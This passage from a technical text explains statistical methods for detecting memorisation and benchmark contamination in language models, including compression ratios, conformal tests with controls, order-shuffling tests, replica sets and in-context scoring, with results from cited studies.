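A different measure uses the word compression for the length of a prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, search for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text exactly when it always picks its most probable next token. The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

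ACR = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt

A text counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1. In the paper's example, a garbled four-token prompt produces the twelve tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question", a ratio of 3. If the shortest prompt for the 60-token gardener item had 40 tokens, its ratio would be 1.5.

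The search starts with five random tokens and changes them step by step to make the text more probable. When a prompt works, the search tries one a token shorter, and when it fails, it adds five tokens. The search can miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio may be too low.

Schwarzschild's group were mainly interested in copyright and wanted a test that a developer could not easily evade. A developer can evade a perplexity test by flattening the model's probabilities, which raises a text's perplexity without changing which token ranks first. When the group told a chat model not to give famous quotations, it no longer completed them in response to ordinary prompts, but a search still found short prompts that produced one.

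With Pythia-1.4B, 48% of famous quotations and 8% of Wikipedia sentences from the training data had a ratio above 1. No random token sequence did, nor did any sentence from news articles published after training. The group took this as a sign that the method resists false positives. They acknowledged that text following a simple rule can have a huge ratio without being memorised, since a chat model can produce a very long text from the prompt "count from 1 to 1000".

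In 2026, Cooper and colleagues obtained a ratio above 1 for ordinary prose that the model could not have seen. They tested Llama 2 13B on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during that year's NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Their search found a 22-token prompt that made the model produce the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. The ratio was 1.21 for "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a well-known line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but a ratio above 1 does not establish that it did.

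This result has some weaknesses as a counterexample. It concerns a single sentence, and the prompt was only one token shorter than that sentence. Cooper's group also relaxed the test, because prompts that the original program marked as successful often failed to produce the text. They required the geometric mean of the token probabilities to be at least 0.9, which allows the whole 23-token sentence to have a probability as low as 9%. The prompt also contained several words from the sentence. Cooper's group suggest penalising reused words, which might bring the ratio below 1, but they have not tested this.

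The ACR can produce false positives like this because it counts tokens instead of bits. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt token can carry up to about 15 bits, and a 22-token prompt up to about 330. At the gardener item's average of 2.5 bits per token, an ordinary 23-token sentence takes only about 58 bits to encode. The prompt can hold far more information than that, even if the model has memorised nothing. Random tokens take about 15 bits each, so a prompt shorter than the random string almost never has enough room. The ACR therefore needs a baseline from comparable unseen sentences, as code length does.

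## Setting a threshold with a known error rate

Some clean items save more bits than others by chance, so the 17 unexplained bits on the gardener item do not prove that the model memorised it. An investigator can find out how unusual that saving is by scoring a set of controls in the same way and ranking the item among them. If the controls are well matched, this test has a known false-positive rate, even though the true distribution of the text is unknown.

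### Ranking an item among its controls

Cooper and colleagues formalise this as a conformal test. The investigator fixes the tested model, the score and a target false-positive rate α in advance, then scores N controls and the suspected item. The item's conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the item) / (N + 1)

and the test flags the item if p is at most α. Suppose the score is the number of bits saved, the gardener item saves 40 bits, and 3 of 199 controls save 40 or more. Then p is 4/200, or 2%, so the test flags the item at a target of 5% but not at 1%.

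The same rule sets a threshold at the Kth-highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1), rounded down. The test flags every item that scores above this threshold. With 199 controls and a target of 1%, K is 2, so an item must score higher than the second-highest control to be flagged.

The proof assumes that the scores of a clean item and its controls are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This holds if the same selection rule produced the item and the controls. The clean item is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The test flags it only if it takes one of the top K places, which has probability K/(N + 1), at most α. When scores tie, the formula ranks the tied controls above the item, which can only make a false flag less likely.

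The argument holds however the scores are distributed, and even if they do not measure memorisation. Anything that raises the scores of both members and non-members also raises the threshold. In an extreme case, Cooper's group asked the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages given in the prompt. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of new ones, so the test would flag none of the passages.

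With N controls, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1), which is 1% for 99 controls. An item that saves one bit more than the best control gets the same p-value as one that saves 1,000 more. If the investigator knew the true distribution, each extra bit saved would halve the bound on the chance of a false alarm. Here, only adding controls can lower the minimum p-value. The investigator could fit a bell curve to the control scores and read smaller probabilities from its tail, but their accuracy would depend on how well the curve fits.

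The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of controls the investigator might have drawn. For 5,000 independent controls and a target of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the actual false-positive rate lies between 0.03% and 0.21% for 95% of possible sets. The rate varies more when sets are smaller. By the same formula, if the threshold is set at the highest of 99 controls, the actual rate exceeds 1% for 37% of sets and 3% for about 5%.

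### Testing many items

The guarantee applies to each item separately, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10 false flags on average in a benchmark of 1,000 clean items. These errors also tend to be correlated, because all the items share one threshold. If an unlucky set of controls led to a threshold with an actual false-positive rate of 3%, the test would flag about 30 of the items on average.

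When the true distribution was known, dividing the 1% error rate among 1,000 items raised the threshold by only 10 bits per item. A conformal test would need at least 99,999 controls to flag an item, because the item's p-value would have to be at most one in 100,000. Cooper's group estimate that they would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false flag at 0.1% across 5,000 passages.

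The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. For J items, the investigator finds the largest r for which the rth-smallest p-value is at most r × δ/J, and flags the r items with the smallest p-values. The false discovery rate is then at most δ. If J is 1,000 and δ is 5%, the procedure with 99 controls flags either no items or at least 200, because no p-value can be below 1%. With 999 controls, it flags either none or at least 20. Cooper and colleagues cite a proof by Bates and others that the limit still holds when all the items share one set of controls, provided the score is continuous and the clean items are independent.

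Even with an accurate false-positive rate, most flags can be wrong if members are rare. In the OLMo 2 experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% flagged 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. If half of the documents under test were members, 79% of the flags would be correct. That share would fall to 17% if 5% of the documents were members, and to less than 1% if 0.2% were. When the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the same scores with δ at 5%, it flagged no members in any of these mixtures.

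### Wikipedia passages from before and after a cutoff

Cooper and colleagues ran the conformal test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage, had it always pick its most probable next token, and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly. They also calculated the probability of the true continuation, so they could choose a threshold for a given false-positive rate.

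| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| The same threshold in bits | 0.07 | 16.8 |
| Members above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

About a quarter of the 10-token matches could be ordinary prediction, since the rate for controls was about a quarter of the rate for members. Without controls, the whole 7.54% would have looked like memorisation. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, which contained text from before the cutoff.

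Longer continuations revealed more memorisation when judged by their probabilities, although the model reproduced far fewer of them exactly. Some new passages continue so predictably that the threshold for 10 tokens had to be a probability of 0.95, so a member could pass only if its ten tokens took less than 0.07 bits in total. A 50-token continuation could take almost 17 bits and still pass.

These probabilities assume top-40 sampling, which keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling makes each of these tokens more probable, so the figures in bits are lower than code lengths under the model's full vocabulary. Any continuation with a token outside the top 40 gets a probability of zero, as 89.6% of the 50-token controls did. Cooper's group repeated the experiment with the full vocabulary, after removing contaminated controls.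 At a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, the bottom row of the table became 1.18% for 10 tokens and 3.70% for 50, so longer continuations also have an advantage with ordinary code lengths.

### Books and their thresholds in bits

Cooper's group also measured how much of four books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. As a control for each, they used a book the same author published after the model's cutoff. They moved a window through both books and, at each position, calculated the top-40 probability of 50 tokens given the 50 before them. They set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten. A factor of ten equals 3.32 bits, so a probability of 10^−21 corresponds to about 70 bits.

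| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Bits for 50 tokens | Share of the book above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 70 | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 80 | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 90 | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | 80 | almost none |

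The ranking argument does not apply to neighbouring windows, because they share most of their text, so these thresholds have no certified false-positive rate. But the results do not depend much on the threshold. When Cooper's group made each one 100,000 times higher, or about 17 bits stricter, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed, along with 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and 46.4% of *The Hunger Games*. A book can also be in the training data and leave almost no trace, as *Killer Instinct* did.

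A threshold of 70 to 90 bits is strict for a novel. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 bytes of English, which would take about 160 bits at the rate Tan, Li and Shen measured for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on new fiction. The threshold is much lower because it has to exclude the most predictable passage in an entire book. It is still far looser than the 17 bits for Wikipedia, partly because some of the Wikipedia controls contained training text. An investigator therefore can't apply a threshold from one kind of text to another. These thresholds also can't be used for full-vocabulary code lengths, because they come from top-40 probabilities.

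Measuring probabilities also finds more memorised text in the books than generating text does. A model would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10^−21. With 100,000 attempts per passage, sampling would recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

### Short benchmark items

A code length can't fall below zero, so a memorised text can stand out only if comparable clean texts take well over zero bits. The clean 10-token continuations took too few bits for this. Multiple-choice answers are worse, because some clean controls will also take almost no bits, and no threshold can separate them from memorised answers.

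Scoring the whole item largely avoids this problem. Bits saved is also a better score than raw code length. With raw code length, the clean questions that are easiest to compress would set the threshold, and a memorised question with several unusual details might not pass it. Bits saved removes some of this variation by comparing the code length with that under a reference model. The false-positive guarantee holds for either score, but the test will miss more memorised items if it uses raw code length.

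### Controls that differ in date, topic or style

Newly written items can serve as controls because the tested model cannot have trained on them, but they can make the test flag too many clean older items. They may mention people, products and events that the model has never encountered, which lengthens their codes for reasons unrelated to memorisation. A threshold based on them would then require too little compression to flag an item.

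In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how much such differences can matter by building classifiers that used only the texts, not the model under test. On eight published datasets, these classifiers separated members from non-members better than the best reported tests that used a model. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the best reported test identified 43.2% of members. Checking whether all the dates in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

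Even a one-month gap between texts can be detected. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from one conference's template. Cooper's Wikipedia controls were up to four years newer than the members, so the date gap could account for some of the memorisation measured in that experiment.

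An investigator can train a similar classifier to tell the suspected items from the controls. If it does better than chance on texts it was not trained on, the two sets differ. A result near chance is reassuring but not conclusive, because Das's group found that sets with similar averages can still have very different outliers, and the threshold of a conformal test depends on those outliers.

A placebo run checks the scores directly by repeating the test on a model that trained on none of the suspected data. Any difference that remains must come from the data themselves. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models of tables rather than text. For a benchmark, an investigator could use a model that finished training before the benchmark was published and check that a 1% test flags about 1% of the items. However, this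 can miss some date effects, because both the items and the newer controls postdate the old model's training. The tested model may have trained on text about events from the year the items appeared, which could help it compress them even if it hasn't memorised them.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes better-matched controls from the part of the training data that a model has not yet reached. Developers usually shuffle the data first, so text from before and after any point in training has the same distribution. The paper uses versions of Pythia saved at step 97,000, about 95% of the way through the first pass over the data. Classifiers that saw only the text had AUCs within about a point of 50%, as expected for matched sets. But the AUCs for raw loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and Min-K%++ were also within 1.5 points of 50%, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.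 A conformal test with these scores and controls would have an accurate false-positive rate but detect almost nothing. The approach also requires public training data and saved intermediate versions of the model, which most developers do not provide.

Filtering can also create a mismatch. MIMIR excludes non-members that overlap with the training data, which removes widely copied text from the non-members but leaves it among the members. Wang and colleagues cite a word-count classifier that reached an AUC of 86% on some of MIMIR's data. Discarding every control with a match on the web causes the same problem, because the remaining controls are unusually original and the benchmark items may not be.

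Differences in topic matter because training on some texts makes similar texts more predictable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* found that scientific papers unseen by both the model and its twin took about 0.061 fewer bits per token under the model trained on the inserted documents, probably because most of the inserted text consisted of other scientific papers. Training once on a particular paper saved only another 0.033 bits per token. For a paper of 1,000 tokens, that is 61 bits from related training and 33 from the paper itself, so if the controls came from another field, the 61 bits could be wrongly counted as memorisation. Similarly, the gardener item will take fewer bits under a model that has trained on thousands of school arithmetic problems, even if the model has never seen that item.

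If one set of controls mixes several kinds of text, the average false-positive rate is still correct, but clean items of one kind may receive most of the false flags. The mixed threshold in this experiment depended mostly on the scientific papers, which had the highest scores, and it caught 3.8% of members. Separate thresholds for each source caught 16.5% of members overall and 52.0% of member posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. However, each of these thresholds depended on fewer controls, so the rates are less certain.

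The best controls for a benchmark would be items that its makers wrote alongside the published ones and then withheld at random. As long as they stay private, chance alone determines which items the model could have seen, so the published and withheld items are exchangeable by design.

### Controls that contain training text

A control from after the cutoff can still contain older text. Cooper's group found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls included text from before the cutoff, and ten of these had some of the highest scores. Removing all 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%. The books had the same problem. *Sunrise on the Reaping* quotes both Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and *The Hunger Games*, and a single well-memorised quotation could have pushed the threshold close to a probability of 1.

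Contaminated controls raise the threshold, so they cause missed detections rather than false alarms. The effect is largest in small control sets. With 99 controls and a target of 1%, one memorised control can determine the threshold. Even new benchmark questions may be contaminated, because a writer may reuse an old problem with minor changes.

Some clean texts are easy to predict, so removing controls just because they score highly would lower the threshold and invalidate the guarantee. For the books, Cooper and colleagues removed a passage only after finding its earlier source and having a person check it.

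### Inserting test items on purpose

Controls determine how often a test flags clean items, but estimating how many memorised items it misses requires known members. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers create some. A developer would choose test items at random, insert them into the training data a known number of times, and hold others out. The results for both groups can then convert a memorisation score into a probability:

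P(contaminated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

This method, called Platt scaling, fits the constants a and b to the inserted and held-out items. The resulting probability also depends on the proportion of inserted items in this calibration set, which may differ from the proportion of contaminated items in a real benchmark.

Wei's group used these probabilities to estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without contamination. They worked with the Hubble models, which come in pairs where only one model trained on inserted test items, so the other model's score is the correct value for the estimate. Each simulated test had 500 items, 30% of them contaminated.

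They tried three corrections. Weighting counts each item in proportion to its probability of being clean. Imputation ignores the model's actual answers and uses estimates of how likely it would have been to answer correctly without contamination, based on a second language model's confidence in the right answer. The combined method blends the two for each item:

corrected result = p × c + (1 − p) × y

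Here p is the probability of contamination, c is the estimated chance of a correct answer without contamination, and y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. If the model gets the gardener item right, and p is 0.9 and c is 0.4, the item counts as 0.46 of a correct answer instead of 1.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on MMLU in percentage points. In the last two columns, the contaminated items were either all easy or all hard, with 64 or 256 copies of each.

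| Correction | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items only | Hard items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined method works well when contamination is heavy and random. With one copy per item, the scores barely differ between contaminated and clean items, but there is little inflation to correct. If only easy items leaked, every correction makes the result worse, because the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway. If only hard items leaked, weighting leaves a test that is too easy. A developer correcting a real score may not know which case applies.

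Calibrating the contamination probabilities took only about 10 inserted items, because Platt scaling fits two constants and the group varied how many copies of each item it inserted. Estimating c took several hundred inserted items. Without inserted items, a rule adapted from Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues' earlier work on inflated scores usually marked about 60% of items as contaminated, twice the true share.

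Calibration on one dataset often works on another, but not reliably. With 64 or 256 copies, weighting based on Min-K% reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 4.7 when calibrated on MMLU and to 5.5 when calibrated on Wikipedia passages. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the Wikipedia calibration reduced the error only from 5.8 to 5.4. With one copy, the same calibration increased the HellaSwag error from 0.9 to 5.7. Min-K%++ transferred worse, and calibrating it on Wikipedia left the error unchanged on all five benchmarks. A developer who expects light contamination would therefore do better to calibrate by inserting items from the benchmark being tested.

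These errors are probably lower than a developer would see in practice. The simulation took the answers to clean items from the uncontaminated model, which removes the random differences between training runs, and every contaminated item was an exact copy. Outsiders could calibrate a threshold the same way if they had access to a model's token probabilities, but only if its developer published the lists of inserted and held-out items.

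## Testing a whole benchmark at once

Averaging the bits saved across a whole benchmark can reveal contamination even when no single item looks suspicious, but the average does not identify which items leaked.

### How pooling helps

Suppose the bits saved on clean items follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 bits. Testing items one at a time at a 1% false-positive rate then requires a threshold of about 35 bits. If contamination saves an extra 2 bits on every item, the share of items above that threshold rises only from 1% to 1.4%.

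The average over 1,000 items varies much less. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance fluctuations, is

15 / √1,000 ≈ 0.47 bits

An average saving of 2 bits is therefore about four standard errors above zero, which would happen by luck roughly once in 80,000 tries.

Real tests are less sensitive than this, partly because the investigator also has to estimate what clean items would save. With 1,000 controls, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.67 bits, so 2 bits is only three standard errors. Related items also carry less information than independent ones. If the benchmark has 100 reading passages with ten questions each, and savings on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the benchmark's average rises from 0.47 to 1.11 bits, and a saving of 2 bits is less than two standard errors.

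Pooling does not reduce bias. If clean benchmark items save 2 bits more than the controls because their style differs slightly, the pooled test gives a false alarm, and adding items makes that alarm look more certain. Controls that are good enough for a 35-bit threshold on single items may be too poorly matched for a pooled test.

The same average saving could come from 2 bits on every item or from 40 bits on one item in twenty. Counting the items above the 35-bit threshold helps to distinguish these cases, because about 14 items would exceed it in the first and about 41 in the second. But about ten of those 41 would be clean, so the investigator still would not know exactly which items to remove.

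### Published order against shuffled orders

A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have memorised that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test for contamination without a reference model or newly written controls. The test compares the file's code length in its published order with its code length after shuffling. The shuffled files contain the same items, so they match the original in topic, style and date.

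The null hypothesis is that the benchmark had no influence on the model. The test also assumes the items are exchangeable, so every order was equally likely before publication. The investigator measures the code length of the published file and of many shuffled versions, then calculates the published file's conformal p-value using the shuffled versions as controls. Because the items are exchangeable, the guarantee on false positives holds exactly for any number of shuffles.

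There is a limit to how many bits the order can save. A file of n different items has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The probability of the published order cannot exceed the sum over all the orders, which is n! times their average probability. Therefore

log2(probability of published order / average probability) ≤ log2(n!)

The limit is the number of bits needed to specify one order of the items. For 1,000 items, that is about 8,529 bits, or 8.5 bits per item.

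Under the null hypothesis, the chance of saving k bits or more over this average is at most 2^−k, as in the no-hypercompression inequality. The distribution of orders is known, unlike that of natural text, because exchangeability gives each order a probability of 1/n!.

The limit applies to the average probability of the orders, not to their average code length. A model that assigns high probability to the next published item needs many bits to encode the start of a different one. Shuffled files can therefore take over log2(n!) more bits on average than the published file. Savings on the wording within each item mostly cancel, because every version of the file contains the same wording. If the model saves 40 bits on the gardener item wherever it appears, those 40 bits don't affect the result of the order test.

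A 1,000-item file has too many orders to score them all, and with 100 shuffles the p-value cannot be below 1/101. Oren's group therefore developed a second version of the test, which splits the file into consecutive blocks, usually 50, and shuffles only within each block. For each block, they subtract the code length in published order from the average code length of the shuffled versions. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is greater than zero. This version can give extremely small p-values, but its false-positive rate is only approximate, and it assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution.

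To test both versions, the group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and inserted ten test sets between one and 100 times each. They first shuffled the items in each set to make them exchangeable. The table gives five of the results.

| Test set | Items | Copies | p-value, whole file | p-value, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
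| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI (relations between sentences) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10^−13 |

All seven sets with at least ten copies had p-values below 0.01, and none of the three single-copy sets was detectable. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, some sets were detectable at two copies, and detection was fairly reliable at around four.

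Oren and colleagues then tested five public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest of 38 p-values was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With 38 tests, a p-value must be below about 0.0013 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, so this result is borderline, as they acknowledge.

Real benchmark files may not be exchangeable. Some have numbered items or near-identical items next to each other, which makes the published order easier for any model to predict. MMLU is a collection of 57 subject tests, and 14 of them gave positive results with models that could not have trained on them, one because it had trained only on biomedical papers and the other because it predated MMLU. The group excluded these 14 tests and combined the rest, getting p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral, but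 no longer regarded these as proof. They recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their items before publication and say so, which would make the files exchangeable.

The test also requires the model to have trained on the items in their published order. If forty websites each carry the ferry question on its own page, the model may memorise the question without learning which item comes next in the file. A developer who splits the file into items and shuffles them before training would also remove the signal.

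### Old items against fresh replicas

Another approach is to write new items in the style of the old ones and compare the code lengths of the two sets. The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on neither set and that both are equally predictable to it. Unlike the order test, this comparison can detect memorised wording even if the training data never contained the items in their published order.

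*Skywork* (2023), the technical report on a Chinese-English language model, made this comparison for 14 models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. GSM8K has an official training set, which developers may train on, and a separate test set. The Skywork team had GPT-4 write similar problems, then measured each model's loss on all three sets, counting both question and answer tokens. The losses below are in natural-log units per token.

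| Model | Test set | Training set | GPT-4 replicas | Test minus replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1.29 | −0.51 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.03 | 0.42 | 1.14 | −0.11 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 1.09 | 0.72 | 1.12 | −0.03 |
| Skywork-13B | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.01 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.33 | +0.03 |

Aquila2-34B needed about 0.74 fewer bits per token on the test set than on the replicas, or 74 bits on a 100-token item. For twelve of the 14 models, the difference in loss was between −0.06 and +0.05. Training on the official training set, which could have made GSM8K's style more familiar than GPT-4's imitation of it, probably doesn't explain Aquila2's result. Qwen-14B had a similarly low loss on the training set, but its loss on the test set was only 0.11 below its loss on the replicas. The team called Aquila2's result an anomaly that needed further study.

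*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) found a related pattern in Aquila2-7B, a smaller model from the same family. The model correctly predicted five tokens in a row 16.3% of the time on GSM8K test items, compared with an average of 11.1% on three reference sets.

A replica set can detect a large leak like this one even if the match is imperfect, but the match matters more for smaller leaks. A difference in loss of 0.05 nats per token is about 7 bits on a 100-token item, far more than the 2 bits that pooling could detect with perfect controls. Llama 2 13B had a slightly higher loss on the test set than on the replicas, so a contaminated model could save a few bits per item and still show no difference. Subtracting the difference for a model known to be clean would remove much of this bias.

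People can write closer replicas than GPT-4 did, but at greater expense. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written without help from language models. They matched it to GSM8K in the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

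The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or none. The group also calculated the log-likelihood per character that each model gave the GSM8K test set. Models that gave it a higher likelihood, and so a shorter code, tended to have larger accuracy gaps (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). Each extra percentage point of gap corresponded to a code about 4 bits shorter for a 250-character item.

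This correlation is weak evidence that memorisation caused the gaps. The likelihoods were for the old problems only, so they also reflect how well each model predicts arithmetic text in general. Subtracting the code length of the new problems would have removed much of that effect. Some models also did not fit the correlation. The base and instruction-trained versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest likelihoods of any model, but similar accuracy gaps. Llemma, a mathematics model whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had a high likelihood and almost no gap. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B, had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reinforcement learning may have leaked the correct reasoning steps without the problems themselves.

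Fresh replicas are also useful for only a limited time, because later models could train on them once they are released. The group initially withheld GSM1k but promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest.

### Compression before and after the cutoff

Newspapers and other sources that keep producing text provide new controls, so nobody has to write them specially. An investigator can measure how well a model compresses text from each month and look for a change at the model's training cutoff. The null hypothesis is that compression does not change at the cutoff, apart from any gradual trend in the text's difficulty.

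In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how well 14 models compressed text from January 2017 to November 2023, using monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles, BBC news stories, program code and scientific papers. The first Llama models and their Llama 2 successors compressed news about equally well up to early 2020. On later news, the first Llama's compression got steadily worse, while Llama 2's stayed level until its training cutoff in September 2022 and then worsened. A general change in news writing would not explain why the two similar models got worse at different times, each after its own cutoff.

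The effect was larger in bigger models. On Wikipedia, the compression rate of the 65-billion-parameter Llama rose from 3.57% for 2017–2022 to 4.67% for 2023. On a 250-byte passage, that is an increase from about 71 bits to 93. The 7-billion-parameter version's rate rose only from 7.42% to 7.75%. Gzip compressed the 2023 articles slightly better than the earlier ones, so they weren't harder for a compressor with no training data. On news, gzip's rate rose by about 2%, compared with 10% for the larger Llama.

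Unfamiliar people and events also lengthen the code, so a worse compression rate after the cutoff does not have to mean that the model memorised individual texts. Newly written controls are affected in the same way. But some of the 2023 Wikipedia versions probably repeated old paragraphs, which would make the measured change too small.

The method can also miss training data. All 14 models compressed scientific papers from 2023 slightly better than earlier ones, although the first Llama's training data included papers from the same repository. Li and colleagues suggest that the consistent style of scientific writing may explain this. The models may also have memorised little of any one paper.

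*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) compares a benchmark with two baselines, one from text that the model probably trained on and one from text published after the model's release. Both baselines match the benchmark in source, format and length. If the new text averages 3.0 bits per token, the old text 2.0 and the benchmark 2.2, the benchmark is much closer to the old text.

Li found that GPT-3 and the larger Llama models had perplexities on passages from three reading-comprehension benchmarks that were close to those on the memorised baseline. The 30-billion-parameter Llama had an even lower perplexity on XSum, a set of BBC articles with summaries, than on the memorised baseline. Li found no relation between perplexity and date for a selection of MMLU's source quizzes from 2017 to 2023.

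The reading-comprehension result is weak evidence of whether the questions leaked. Li scored only the passages, which come from Wikipedia, so a model that had trained on Wikipedia but never seen the benchmarks could produce the same result. The new baseline also used recently created articles, whose subjects may have been more obscure than those in the benchmarks.

### Adding other items as context

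A fourth design uses the tested model as its own reference. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which measures whether an item becomes more or less predictable when another item from the same dataset comes before it. Items from an unfamiliar dataset should become more predictable, because the added item gives the model information about format, style and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the dataset, the added item provides little new information and may disrupt the recall of memorised wording.

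The procedure measures an item's average log-probability per token alone and after another randomly chosen item, then averages the change over five random choices. It skips the item's first ten tokens, where the switch from one item to the next could affect the result. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose probability falls when they follow another item. If the scored part of the gardener item takes 125 bits alone, the item counts towards the score if that part takes 131 bits after another item, but not if it takes 118.

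This is compatible with the order test. In a contaminated model, the item just before the gardener item in the published file could make the gardener item more predictable, while a random item makes it less predictable.

The group tested 13 models with known training data. CoDeC scores separated datasets in the training data from newer ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 90% for the zlib ratio and 76% for raw loss. The AUC measures how well the scores separate whole datasets, not individual items. Nearly all training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen ones below 60%. The group considers scores between 60% and 80% ambiguous and recommends comparing several models on the same dataset.

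Part of this separation could come from the datasets containing different kinds of text. The training datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and program code, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, news and an office chat log. A second experiment avoids this problem by fine-tuning four models on individual datasets. Scores rose above 90% on each dataset, whatever the starting score.

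CoDeC has no null hypothesis with a known distribution, so it cannot provide a false-positive rate. With 1,000 independent items, random variation in the score is at most about 1.6 percentage points, but nobody knows what a clean benchmark should score. Very diverse text can score up to 60% without contamination, because a random item from the same dataset then gives the model little help. A dataset of 1,000 nearly identical items scores low even if the model trained on it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on everything, apparently because chat and reasoning training had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

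A high score also does not show that the test items were in the training data. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. A model trained on a benchmark's official training set could therefore get a high CoDeC score on a test set that never leaked. In OLMo 7B, an open model, scores on the training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 477,000, by which point the model had trained on only about 2% of its data. This suggests that CoDeC mostly measures familiarity with a kind of text. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not establish strict membership.

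### Base models that write out the test set

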